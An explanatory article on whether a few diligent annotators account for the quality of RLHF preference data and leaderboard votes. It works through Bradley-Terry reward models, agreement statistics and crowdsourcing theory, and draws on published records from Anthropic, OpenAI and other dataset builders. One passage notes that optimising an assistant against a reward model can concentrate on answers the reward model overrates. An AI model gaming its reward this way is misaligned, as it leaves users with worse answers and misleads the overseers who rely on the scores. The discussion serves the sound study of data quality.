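# Whether a Few Careful Annotators Carry the Quality of Preference Data

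## What preference data is and what it means for a few people to carry its quality

Preference data consist of people's choices between two or more language model answers, or the scores they gave those answers. Developers use these data to train and rank models. The annotators who supply the judgments, also called raters, labelers or workers, may be crowdworkers, contractors, subject experts or ordinary users. Some read all the answers and apply the instructions, while others tire, guess or click at random. Because effort varies this much, a few diligent people could in principle supply most of a dataset's value.

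Preference data became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people, or a model of their judgments, rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that independently proposed, in 2011, to infer an agent's objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Its best-known early use on a general assistant was OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on the judgments of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

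### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

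A training record of this comparison holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. The annotator may have known who was in office, or may have just liked the longer and more cautious reply. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as a rating on a five-point or eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain choice before training.

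The developer then trains a reward model on many such records. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for each pair of prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, turns the gap between two of these numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of one point gives about 73 percent, and a gap of two gives about 88 percent. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

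Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In the standard version, the developer minimises the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all n comparisons. Each comparison has the same weight, 1/n, whoever made it. Liu, Shi and Sun note that this assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism, although in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Researchers have proposed reliability weights, which set how much each annotator's labels count, but the standard formula has none.

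When every label has equal weight, someone who labels 800 comparisons has 80 times the weight of someone who labels ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes more broadly from the same arithmetic that pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score also reflects how the developer sampled people and which loss function they chose. A prolific annotator with unusual taste therefore shifts the training target, even without making any mistakes.

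Some labels change the reward model more than others, even though each counts equally in the average. Suppose the model already scores answer A two points above answer B. It then assigns a probability of 88 percent to a vote for A, so one more such vote barely changes the scores. A vote for B changes them about seven times as much. A careless label on a clear-cut comparison can therefore do more damage than one correct label undoes.

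One common departure from the plain average weights comparisons by prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. When they shuffled these into one pool, the reward model overfitted, so they grouped all the comparisons from each prompt and divided by their number. This prevents a prompt with many answers from dominating, but a labeler who ranks many prompts has as much influence as before. Because one ranking yields many comparisons, a dataset's size in comparisons can overstate the number of separate human judgments in it.

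In the last step, the reward model replaces the annotators. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, again giving each comparison equal weight.

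Liu, Shi and Sun warn that optimising an assistant against a reward model can concentrate on the answers that the reward model overrates. This means a reward model that is accurate on average may still produce a poor assistant. Improvements in the labels, in the reward model's predictions and in the final assistant are therefore separate findings.

### The same vote on public leaderboards

People also use preference data to rank finished models. The best-known example is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare models for free. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its main mode. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models picked by the platform, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear after the vote. Arena computes its leaderboard with the same Bradley-Terry formula,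 but gives a score to each model instead of each answer.

Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard of 22 November. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model. On the conventional Elo scale, where 400 points stand for odds of ten to one, a seven-point lead means the leader should win about 51 of every 100 decisive votes against the runner-up. With a margin this thin, a modest number of voters could conceivably decide the order.

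Arena's voting rules don't spread votes evenly over people. Its *FAQ* invites visitors to vote as often as they like and excludes only votes cast when the models' names are visible. The company, then called LMArena, described a reweighting feature in its ranking code, but that feature compensates for models with few battles, not for differences among voters. A few people could therefore supply many of the votes, though the rules are not evidence that they do.

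*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found good agreement between the votes of the crowd and those of expert raters. The site had about 240,000 votes at the time. This is reassuring about the crowd as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the accuracy is spread across the crowd or concentrated in part of it.

### Three meanings of "carry"

Saying that a few people carry a dataset's quality can mean that they supply most of the labels (concentration), that they are more accurate than the other annotators, or that the model trained on the data would be worse without their labels (dependence). Accuracy is the probability that an annotator's choice matches the right answer, where one exists. Dependence is how much more the model worsens when these people's labels are removed than when the same number of labels is removed at random. The comparison is needed because a smaller dataset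 usually gives a worse model, no matter whose labels are removed.

An invented example shows how the three differ. Ten people label 1,000 comparisons that have right answers, and the question is whether two of the labelers, Ana and Ben, carry the dataset.

Suppose Ana and Ben label 400 comparisons each, the other eight annotators label 25 each, and all ten are right 75 percent of the time on the same mix of topics. The labels are highly concentrated, with 80 percent coming from two people, but the quality of the data doesn't depend on those two. Deleting Ana and Ben's 800 labels leaves 200 that are 75 percent right, and so does deleting 800 at random.

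If Ana and Ben instead label only 20 comparisons each and are right 95 percent of the time, while the others label 120 each and are right 75 percent of the time, the whole dataset is 75.8 percent right. Although Ana and Ben are far more accurate than their colleagues, removing their labels would lower this only to 75.0 percent, because they label so few comparisons.

Dependence can also arise without either of the other two. Suppose all ten people label 100 comparisons each, all at 75 percent, but only Ana and Ben read Portuguese. They label all the Portuguese prompts and nothing else. Removing their 200 labels leaves the reward model without any Portuguese examples, whereas removing 200 labels at random would leave about 160 of them.

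People usually mean a combination of concentration, accuracy and dependence. If Ana and Ben label 400 comparisons each at 95 percent accuracy and the others label 25 each at 75 percent, the dataset is 91 percent correct with Ana and Ben's labels and 75 percent correct without them. Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. A count of labels per person is enough to establish concentration. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key or a substitute for one. Establishing dependence requires removing the labels and then retraining the model or recomputing the ranking.

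### Measuring agreement

For want of an answer key, researchers often measure agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, each consisting of a longer and a shorter answer, with these results:

| | Second annotator chose the longer | Second annotator chose the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose the longer | 60 | 20 |
| First annotator chose the shorter | 10 | 10 |

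The two annotators agree on 60 + 10 = 70 pairs, so raw agreement is 70 percent. The first chose the longer answer 80 percent of the time and the second 70 percent. Two people choosing at random at those rates, without reading the answers, would still agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent of pairs.

Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). Here that is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

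Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It computes expected disagreement from all the labels pooled together, ignoring who gave which. The two annotators gave 200 labels in total, 150 for the longer answer and 50 for the shorter, and two labels drawn at random from that pool differ about 37.7 percent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30 / 0.377, or about 0.20. In this small case it hardly differs from kappa, but it also handles more than two annotators, missing labels and graded scales, which suits datasets where many people each label a small part. Neither measure helps where every comparison has only one annotator.

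The correction for chance accounts for a shared bias only when the recorded labels capture it. Suppose the interface had put the longer answer on the left half of the time, and the researcher had recorded "left" and "right" instead of "longer" and "shorter". Each annotator would have chosen "left" about half the time, so expected agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.40 for the same judgments. The shared habit of picking the longer answer would then count as real agreement. (With the same even split, the 72.6 percent raw agreement that Ouyang and colleagues report among their training labelers would give a kappa of about 0.45.) High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because people who share a bias also agree.

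### Care, skill and shared taste

Many prompts have no right answer, unlike the question about the South African president. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish. If the user also wants every sentence to start with the letter g, a program can check the first letters, but there is no answer key for which poem is better. Even for factual questions, the preferred answer may only be the better of two wrong ones.

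Human judgment is also most needed where an annotator's accuracy is hardest to define and check. For mathematics and coding, developers can often replace preference labels with automatic checks of correctness. Liu, Shi and Sun regard the two methods as complementary, with human feedback still necessary for subjective matters such as tone and style.

A careful annotator, one who reads the material and applies the instructions, may still choose badly because they don't know enough about the subject. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards a confident but wrong answer. Two annotators with equal care and knowledge may also differ because one prefers brevity and the other prefers detail. In a table of choices, gaps in knowledge, differences in taste and random clicking all look like disagreement.

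Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, make the difficulty precise. In their model, an annotator treats a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On a careful comparison, the annotator picks the first answer with probability p; an expert who checks the work picks it with probability q. The two then agree with probability

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

An annotator who is careful every time has η = 1. On a clear comparison, with p and q both at 0.95, this annotator agrees with the expert about 90 percent of the time. A coin-flipper agrees 50 percent of the time, so the expert could tell the two apart with a handful of checks. On a close call, with p and q both at 0.6, the careful annotator's rate falls to 52 percent, and the expert would learn almost nothing from a handful of checks. If the annotator's taste is the reverse of the expert's, with p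 at 0.05 and q at 0.95, the rate is below 10 percent, so a careful annotator who disagrees with the expert scores far worse than a spammer, an annotator whose labels carry no information.

More data of the same kind does not necessarily solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, when annotators differ in their preferences, identifying the hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers rather than choices between two. Studies of careful annotators therefore rely on proxies such as agreement, time spent, performance on items with a known answer, or self-consistency, meaning how often a person gives the same judgment when an item is repeated. Each proxy can mislead. A slow reader may lack knowledge, and a person who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent.

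## What theory says about a reliable minority

Because no proxy identifies careful annotators with certainty, theoretical work starts by assuming that a developer already knows each annotator's accuracy, then calculates how much of a dataset's value comes from the best few. In the usual models, each comparison has two options, one of them right, and each annotator picks the right one with a fixed probability p. Errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The results show how much a dataset would depend on its best annotators if accuracy varied by a given amount, but not whether real annotators vary that much.

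### The best weight for a vote

Suppose a developer considers two answers, A and B, equally likely to be better, and annotators make independent errors. A vote for A from an annotator with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as probable if A is better as it is if B is better. This ratio is 19 for p = 0.95, 3 for p = 0.75, and 1.5 for p = 0.60. Because the errors are independent, the ratios of several votes multiply, so their logarithms add. The developer should therefore add log(p/(1 − p)) for each vote for A, subtract it for each vote for B, and choose A if the total is positive. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

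The weights are 2.94 at p = 0.95, 1.10 at 0.75 and 0.41 at 0.60. One annotator at 0.95 outweighs two at 0.75 but not three, and it takes eight at 0.60 to outweigh the same person. An annotator who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, because the opposite of their choice is more likely to be right.

Giving every annotator an equal vote can be less accurate than ignoring most of them. If one annotator who is right 95 percent of the time votes with two who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 82 percent of the time.

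### How much a label contributes

If an annotator votes the right way with probability p, each vote moves the weighted total towards the right answer by (2p − 1) × log(p/(1 − p)) on average. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the sum of this quantity over all annotators governs how fast the error rate of the best rule shrinks.

Near p = 0.5 the logarithm is approximately 2(2p − 1), so the average contribution is approximately 2(2p − 1)². The factor 2p − 1 is squared because a less accurate annotator is right less often and also deserves less weight. The value of (2p − 1)² is 0.04 at p = 0.60 and 0.01 at p = 0.55, so by this measure it takes four labels at 0.55 to match one at 0.60.

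Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, based a theory of crowdsourcing on this measure. They write q for the average of (2p − 1)² over a crowd, and show that reducing the error rate to ε requires a number of labels per item proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε). That many labels are enough for any crowd with the given q, and no method can reach ε with substantially fewer for every such crowd.

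The simplest case has only two kinds of worker. "Hammers" are always right and make up a share q of the crowd, and the rest are spammers, who flip coins. Even a developer who knew which workers were hammers would have to guess when only spammers had labelled an item. With ℓ labels per item, the error rate therefore cannot fall below ½(1 − q)^ℓ. If 10 percent of the crowd are hammers, this developer needs 38 labels per item to reduce the error rate to 1 percent. If 30 percent are hammers, 11 labels are enough.

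Majority voting needs far more labels, and the number grows as 1/q² in the worst case. In the crowd with 10 percent hammers, a randomly chosen label is right 55 percent of the time, and majority voting needs over 500 labels per item to reach the same 1 percent error rate. All of this crowd's information comes from the hammers, and counting every vote equally wastes most of it.

Karger and colleagues come close to the ideal without knowing who the hammers are. Their method compares workers' answers with one another, so it needs workers to label overlapping sets of items. The number of other labels on each item, multiplied by the number of other items each worker labels, must exceed 1/q², which is 100 for the crowd with 10 percent hammers. Below that threshold, the method did no better than a majority vote in their simulations. A preference dataset with one label per comparison has no such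 overlap.

The theory also assumes that workers come and go and that nobody can rehire the good ones. Karger and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to beat their method must track workers. A developer with a standing team of contractors can do that. If some of those contractors were infallible, one label from an infallible contractor would be enough for each item.

The squared relationship also holds for the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability along with the scores. It multiplies the gap between two scores by a competence β, which is 1 for an ideal annotator and 0 for a spammer. When the two scores are nearly equal, the information a label gives about the gap is proportional to β², so an annotator with β = 0.5 contributes a quarter as much as an ideal one.

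### Ten careful annotators in a hundred

Imagine 100 annotators who each label the same number of comparisons, so that there is no concentration. Ten of them have an accuracy of 0.95. How much these ten contribute depends on the other 90:

| Accuracy of the other 90 | Share of all labels that are right | The ten's share of the total (2p − 1)² | The ten's share of the total (2p − 1) × log(p/(1 − p)) |
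|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 63.5% | 69% | 78% |
| 0.65 | 68% | 50% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 26% | 35% |

In the top row, the ten contribute 10 × 0.81 = 8.1 and the other 90 contribute 90 × 0.04 = 3.6, so the ten account for 69 percent of the total. Raising the others' accuracy to 0.75 increases their contribution to 22.5, and the ten's share drops to 26 percent although their own accuracy hasn't changed. The last column is higher throughout because the squared measure is accurate only near chance and undervalues annotators at 0.95. On either measure, whether a few annotators carry the quality depends mostly on how bad the majority is.

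If the other annotators have an accuracy of 0.60, removing the ten reliable ones leaves 31 percent of the total (2p − 1)², while removing ten people at random leaves about 90 percent on average. If the others have an accuracy of 0.75, removing the ten leaves 74 percent. The share of correct labels is a poor guide to this loss, since it falls only from 63.5 to 60 percent in the first case.

These shares assume that the developer uses the best weights. With equal weights, the result depends on the surplus of right votes over wrong ones, and the ten supply only a third of that surplus when the others have an accuracy of 0.60. By the near-chance approximation, equal voting then needs about 60 percent more labels than ideal weighting. When the others have an accuracy of 0.75, it needs only about 5 percent more, so finding the ten would hardly be worth the effort.

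### What average agreement cannot reveal

A developer who doesn't know anyone's accuracy may look at how often annotators agree. The formula for how often a careful annotator matches an expert applies to any two annotators. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they agree with probability

[1 + (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)] / 2.

In a large pool, the average agreement between two annotators is about (1 + m²)/2, where p is an annotator's accuracy and m is the mean of 2p − 1. Average agreement therefore depends only on average accuracy, not on how accuracy varies between people. The information in the labels does depend on that variation, because it depends on the mean of (2p − 1)².

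An average agreement of 63 percent implies that m, the average of 2p − 1 where p is an annotator's accuracy, is about 0.51. Very different pools fit that figure. If everyone has an accuracy of about 0.755, any fifth of the annotators supplies a fifth of the information, measured as the total of (2p − 1)². If 20 percent are perfect and the rest have an accuracy of about 0.69, the perfect fifth supplies about 62 percent of it. The pool could also be 51 percent perfect annotators and 49 percent who flip coins. The 72.6 percent agreement among InstructGPT's training labelers is just as ambiguous. If every comparison had a right answer, it would fit a team whose members all have an accuracy of about 0.84, or a team in which half are always right and the other half are right 67 percent of the time.

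A real crowd shows the same ambiguity in q. Karger and colleagues asked 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge which of two colours was closer to a third. They estimated q at about 0.175. That value fits a crowd in which everyone is right 71 percent of the time, but it also fits one in which 17.5 percent are always right and the rest guess.

Breaking agreement down by annotator is more revealing. In the pool where 20 percent of annotators are perfect, a perfect annotator agrees with a random colleague about 75 percent of the time, and any other annotator does so about 60 percent of the time. In the uniform pool, everyone's rate is 63 percent. Methods that estimate accuracy from the labels use these differences, but they need enough shared items to distinguish a real difference from chance.

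### Independent errors and shared errors

When annotators make independent errors, adding more annotators can make up for low individual accuracy. If each annotator is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. A developer with enough money can therefore replace a few careful annotators with many mediocre ones.

Shared errors bias the result, and more labels don't remove the bias. Suppose 60 percent of comparisons are easy, and each annotator gets them right with probability 0.9. In the other 40 percent, the worse answer is longer and sounds more confident, so each annotator is right with probability only 0.45. One annotator is right on 72 percent of all comparisons, and a majority of five is right on 76 percent. But a majority of 101 is right on 66 percent, because it usually picks the wrong answer in the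 tricky comparisons. As the panel grows further, its accuracy falls towards 60 percent.

*The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016) reports a finding by Mirta Galesic and colleagues that groups of about five to seven people are likely to do better than larger groups on qualitative questions, such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms.

The same limit applies to numerical scores. If each annotator's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n scores has an error variance of σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With a correlation of 0.2, the average is never more accurate than that of five independent annotators, however many people contribute. Ten careful annotators who learned the same habits from the same training session, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, are only as accurate as between three and four independent ones. Any bias they all share adds to this error.

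*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) describes a model in which the minority matters because it has extra evidence. Most judges, the "laypeople", have only one shared piece of evidence, and all report the same estimate. A few "mavens" also have private evidence and combine the two. If 10 percent of the judges are mavens and each gives the private evidence half the weight, it gets only 5 percent of the weight in the crowd's average. Additional laypeople would repeat the shared evidence, including any error in it, so in such a crowd no number of extra labels from the majority can replace the minority's labels. Dependence on the minority can therefore be much stronger than the (2p − 1)² shares suggest.

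### Recovering good ratings when most raters are unreliable

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a harsher case. A manager wants to find the best of n items, say the top half, using n raters. Only a share α of the raters is reliable. The others may answer at random, collude, or adapt their answers to those of the reliable raters. Each rater scores a limited number of randomly assigned items, and the manager personally scores a few.

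They prove that the manager can, with a probability of at least 99 percent, choose items whose average quality is within a small tolerance ε of that of the true best set, even when α is well below one half. Neither the manager's workload nor each rater's has to grow with n.

The method works because reliable raters roughly agree on which items are good, so they form a large cluster. If 10 percent of raters are reliable, at most ten separate clusters of that size can exist. The manager keeps the cluster whose favourites best match the manager's own scores. Two raters seldom score the same item, so the algorithm cannot compare them directly. Instead, it fills in the missing scores by looking for a simple pattern across the whole table. It also limits how many items each rater can place at the top, so that a spammer cannot gain influence by giving more high scores than honest raters do.

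The manager's own scores are needed when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but swap the items, praising item 7 whenever a reliable rater would praise item 12. The table of scores would then contain two equally coherent groups of raters, and the manager would need a trusted judgment to tell which group to believe.

To count as reliable, raters need only make their errors independently and, when the manager thinks one item is clearly better than another, think so too on average. Raters who match the manager's yes-or-no verdicts only 60 percent of the time still qualify, although the guarantee is weaker.

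The number of trusted judgments needed grows only slowly as reliable raters become scarcer, in proportion to log(1/αβε)/(βε²), where β is the share of items the manager wants to keep. But the number of ratings per worker grows as 1/(βα³ε⁴), so each worker has to give 125 times as many if 10 percent of raters are reliable instead of 50 percent. For α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify, the formulas give roughly 1,000 trusted judgments and 20 million ratings per worker. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their bound on workers' ratings is probably not the best possible. As it stands, the theorem proves that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but the number of ratings it requires is impractical for a minority this small.

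### Averaging a selected few

A simpler approach is to choose the people with the best track records, weight them equally and ignore everyone else. *The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) tested this in simulations and on 90 existing datasets, and found that averaging the judgments of five knowledgeable people gave very accurate results in a wide range of settings.

*Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, draws partly on a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters. When the researchers chose forecasters at random, larger groups always did better. But when they ranked forecasters by accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average of the ten best beat the average of the whole panel, and adding more people to those ten made their average less accurate.

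A few people can be enough because averaging has diminishing returns. Soll, one of the three researchers, asks his students to guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a water bottle. A single student's guess is typically off by $45, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Going from one person to two helps as much as going from ten to 50. Dropping most of a crowd therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, and if the people dropped are the least accurate, the average can improve.

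The pools of 100 annotators follow the same pattern. If the other 90 have an accuracy of 0.60 and all 100 votes count equally, the majority is wrong about once in 500 comparisons, compared with about once in 30,000 when only the ten careful annotators vote. If the other 90 have an accuracy of 0.75, the majority of all 100 is wrong less than once in a million comparisons, so using only the ten makes the result worse.

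More recent work on forecasting also favours selection. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that prediction markets and polls identify elite forecasters equally well, and advises managers to use small, select crowds. These results show that a group can do without most of its members, but they do not test whether it depends on its best ones. The same group may be nearly as good if it loses its best members instead.

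Selecting reliable annotators also requires a track record. Economic forecasters get one automatically when the official figures come out, but most comparisons between model answers are never checked against a known result. A short record can mislead, since an annotator with an accuracy of 0.75 has about a 6 percent chance of answering all ten of ten gold questions (items with known answers) correctly. A naive estimate would then put p at 1 and the log-odds weight at infinity.

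*Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* (Huang, Broomell and Golman) proposes a statistical test of whether past judgments justify replacing the simple average with a weighted one. In one simulation with two judges, one judge's errors had four times the variance of the other's, yet after ten judgments from each, the test still did not justify unequal weights. Choosing a few people and weighting them equally reduces this problem because it requires fewer estimates than weighting everyone separately, but a short record can still lead to choosing the wrong people.

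### Where the assumptions fail for matters of taste

All these results assume that each comparison has a right answer, or that someone's judgment can be treated as one. Karger and colleagues suggest that a developer may define the truth as whatever most of the crowd would choose. For matters of taste, p then measures how often a person agrees with the majority. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer brief answers and 30 percent prefer detailed ones. On a comparison between a brief and a detailed answer, a randomly chosen careful reader agrees with the majority with probability 0.7, but a careful reader who always prefers detail never does. If half of that reader's comparisons are of this kind and they agree with the majority on 60 percent of the rest, their measured accuracy is 0.30. Their log-odds weight is then −0.85, so the "best" rule counts each of their votes as evidence for the other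 answer.

Steinhardt and colleagues' method allows reliable raters to be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. Careful raters who share a different taste would form their own coherent cluster, which this manager would reject, though another manager might keep them and reject the raters this one trusts.

The independence assumption also fails, because people with the same taste disagree with the majority on the same items. Disagreement caused by differing tastes can also be mistaken for carelessness. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) assumes that a fully attentive user chooses an answer with probability equal to the share of the population that prefers it.

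Under this assumption, if careful readers would split 60–40 between two answers, fully attentive users choose the more popular one 60 percent of the time. Users who read only a fifth of their comparisons and flip a coin on the rest produce the same 60 percent if all careful readers prefer the same answer. The developer cannot tell these two cases apart from the votes alone, however many there are. Doing so requires outside knowledge of how careful readers would split, which Cai and Li suggest estimating by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples.

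How a developer should handle a real split in preferences depends on the purpose. *Making better decisions in groups* notes that a simple majority may seem fairest when people's preferences differ widely, but often recommends weighting by reliability because the outcome depends on how good each person's information is. If the aim is to learn what share of users prefers an answer, spammers still distort the estimate. When half the labels are coin flips, a true 60–40 split looks like 55–45. But even without spammers, a handful of careful people is too few. Ten careful annotators drawn at random would estimate the 60 percent with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and it would take about 1,000 to reduce that to 1.5.

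## Records of who labelled the datasets and how far they agreed

Theory shows what a reliable minority of annotators could contribute, but not whether real datasets have one. A few developers have published details of who labelled their data, mostly in 2022 and 2023. In several of these datasets, a few annotators gave a large share of the labels. The developers usually also report an average agreement rate, which is weaker evidence about accuracy because it doesn't show how much individual annotators differ.

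### Twenty prolific crowdworkers at Anthropic

In the best-known case, Anthropic researchers invited experienced US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to chat with a language model (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one or, in a separate task, the more harmful one.

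Roughly 20 workers soon produced about 80 percent of the data. The researchers evaluated only these prolific workers and listed the ones they wanted to keep. They looked mainly at how sophisticated and varied a worker's conversations were, not at which replies the worker chose. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to spot-check than labels.

The 80 percent figure describes the data at the time of this selection. Anthropic later hired more people through Upwork, a freelancing platform, so the finished dataset of about 160,000 comparisons could be more or less concentrated. The researchers left out the comparisons with the weakest expressed preference and weighted the rest equally, as in the standard formula.

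The researchers did eventually check the labels, using about 320 comparisons. They agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, which they called poor by the standards of similar projects. (In a sample of this size, chance alone could move the figure by about five points either way.)

Estimating the crowdworkers' accuracy from their 63 percent agreement with the researchers requires an assumption about how accurate the researchers were. If every comparison had a right answer and the two groups made independent errors, researchers who were right 90 percent of the time would mean the crowdworkers were right about 66 percent of the time. With researchers who were right only 75 percent of the time, the estimate for the crowdworkers rises to about 76 percent. Neither estimate shows whether the prolific crowdworkers were more accurate than the rest.

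Bai and colleagues also compared both groups with a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices. As expected, the reward model agreed most with the crowdworkers, but its largest version also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This may be because training on many people's labels averages out their random errors, which can make a reward model more accurate than a typical annotator. However, the difference was small, and the researchers suspected that these 320 comparisons were unrepresentative, because the reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

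Averaging would not remove errors that the crowdworkers shared. For example, they often preferred replies with broken web links, and the researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

### Prolific workers and copied templates

Anthropic's data on harmful answers also came mostly from a small group of workers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 US crowdworkers to provoke language models into bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming. About 50 of them made about 80 percent of the 38,961 attempts, or roughly 620 each, compared with 28 for each of the others. Workers also chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, so the preference labels were probably about as concentrated as the attempts. Anthropic trained a reward model for harmlessness on part of these labels.

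Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so working faster raised their hourly pay. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a certain letter for a certain group, changing the letter and group each time. Ganguli and colleagues classed this as low-quality data. A worker with a high label count may therefore have been diligent or found a shortcut.

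The researchers also estimated how good each worker was at eliciting harmful replies, and found that some were much more effective than others. Their main results, on how hard different models were to attack, held after they controlled statistically for the individual worker. This is some evidence that the comparison between models did not depend on particular people. The researchers did not test whether the harmlessness reward model would have been worse without its most prolific contributors.

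Three reviewers later judged whether 1,000 of the attempts had succeeded. Their agreement with one another and with the worker who made the attempt was low. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no. Leaving out the workers' own ratings raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55, so part of the disagreement came from workers rating their attempts differently than the reviewers did.

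### Screened teams

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI selected the InstructGPT contractors partly by having candidates flag sensitive text, rank model answers and write replies to delicate prompts. They preferred candidates who agreed with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time on flagging and ranking, and whose replies scored at least six out of seven.

They also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening, to judge the finished models. These people agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened labelers who produced the training data. The gap is larger than the reported margins of error, but it could come from easier comparisons or more similar tastes in the second group, so it doesn't show which group was more careful.

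Another of their experiments comes closer to testing dependence on particular labelers. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on 72.4 percent of the time and those of the group left out 69.6 percent of the time, a difference of 2.8 points. But the experiment didn't single out the most careful or most prolific labelers, whose absence might matter more. The small difference may also reflect the screening, since labelers chosen for agreeing with the same researchers are likely to resemble one another.

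A team at Peking University used about 70 crowdworkers for a larger dataset. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains about 362,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. If the work was evenly spread, each person made over 5,000 comparisons of each kind. Even then, the tastes of 70 people would determine what a model learned from these data. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers had similar cultural backgrounds.

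The agreement rates in BeaverTails varied with the question:

| Judgment | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer safe? | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| Which answer is less harmful? | 60.9% | 0.22 |

The kappas in the last column are derived from the published rates, assuming that every annotator labelled about 55 percent of answers unsafe (the overall share) and chose the first answer in half of all comparisons. The same team agreed well when sorting answers into safe and unsafe, but poorly when choosing between two answers. They were evidently reading the answers, so low agreement on preferences is not good evidence that annotators are careless.

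A quality-control department re-evaluated the crowdworkers' annotations. If its staff corrected many mistakes, part of the dataset's quality came from people who would not appear in a count of labels per crowdworker.

### Volunteers and named profiles

More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies, rated messages and ranked answers for *OpenAssistant Conversations*, a public dataset from 2023 that anyone could contribute to. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and warn that this could bias it. The volunteers completed about 625,000 tasks, or 46 per person on average, but an average is a poor guide to what a typical volunteer did when a few people do much of the work.

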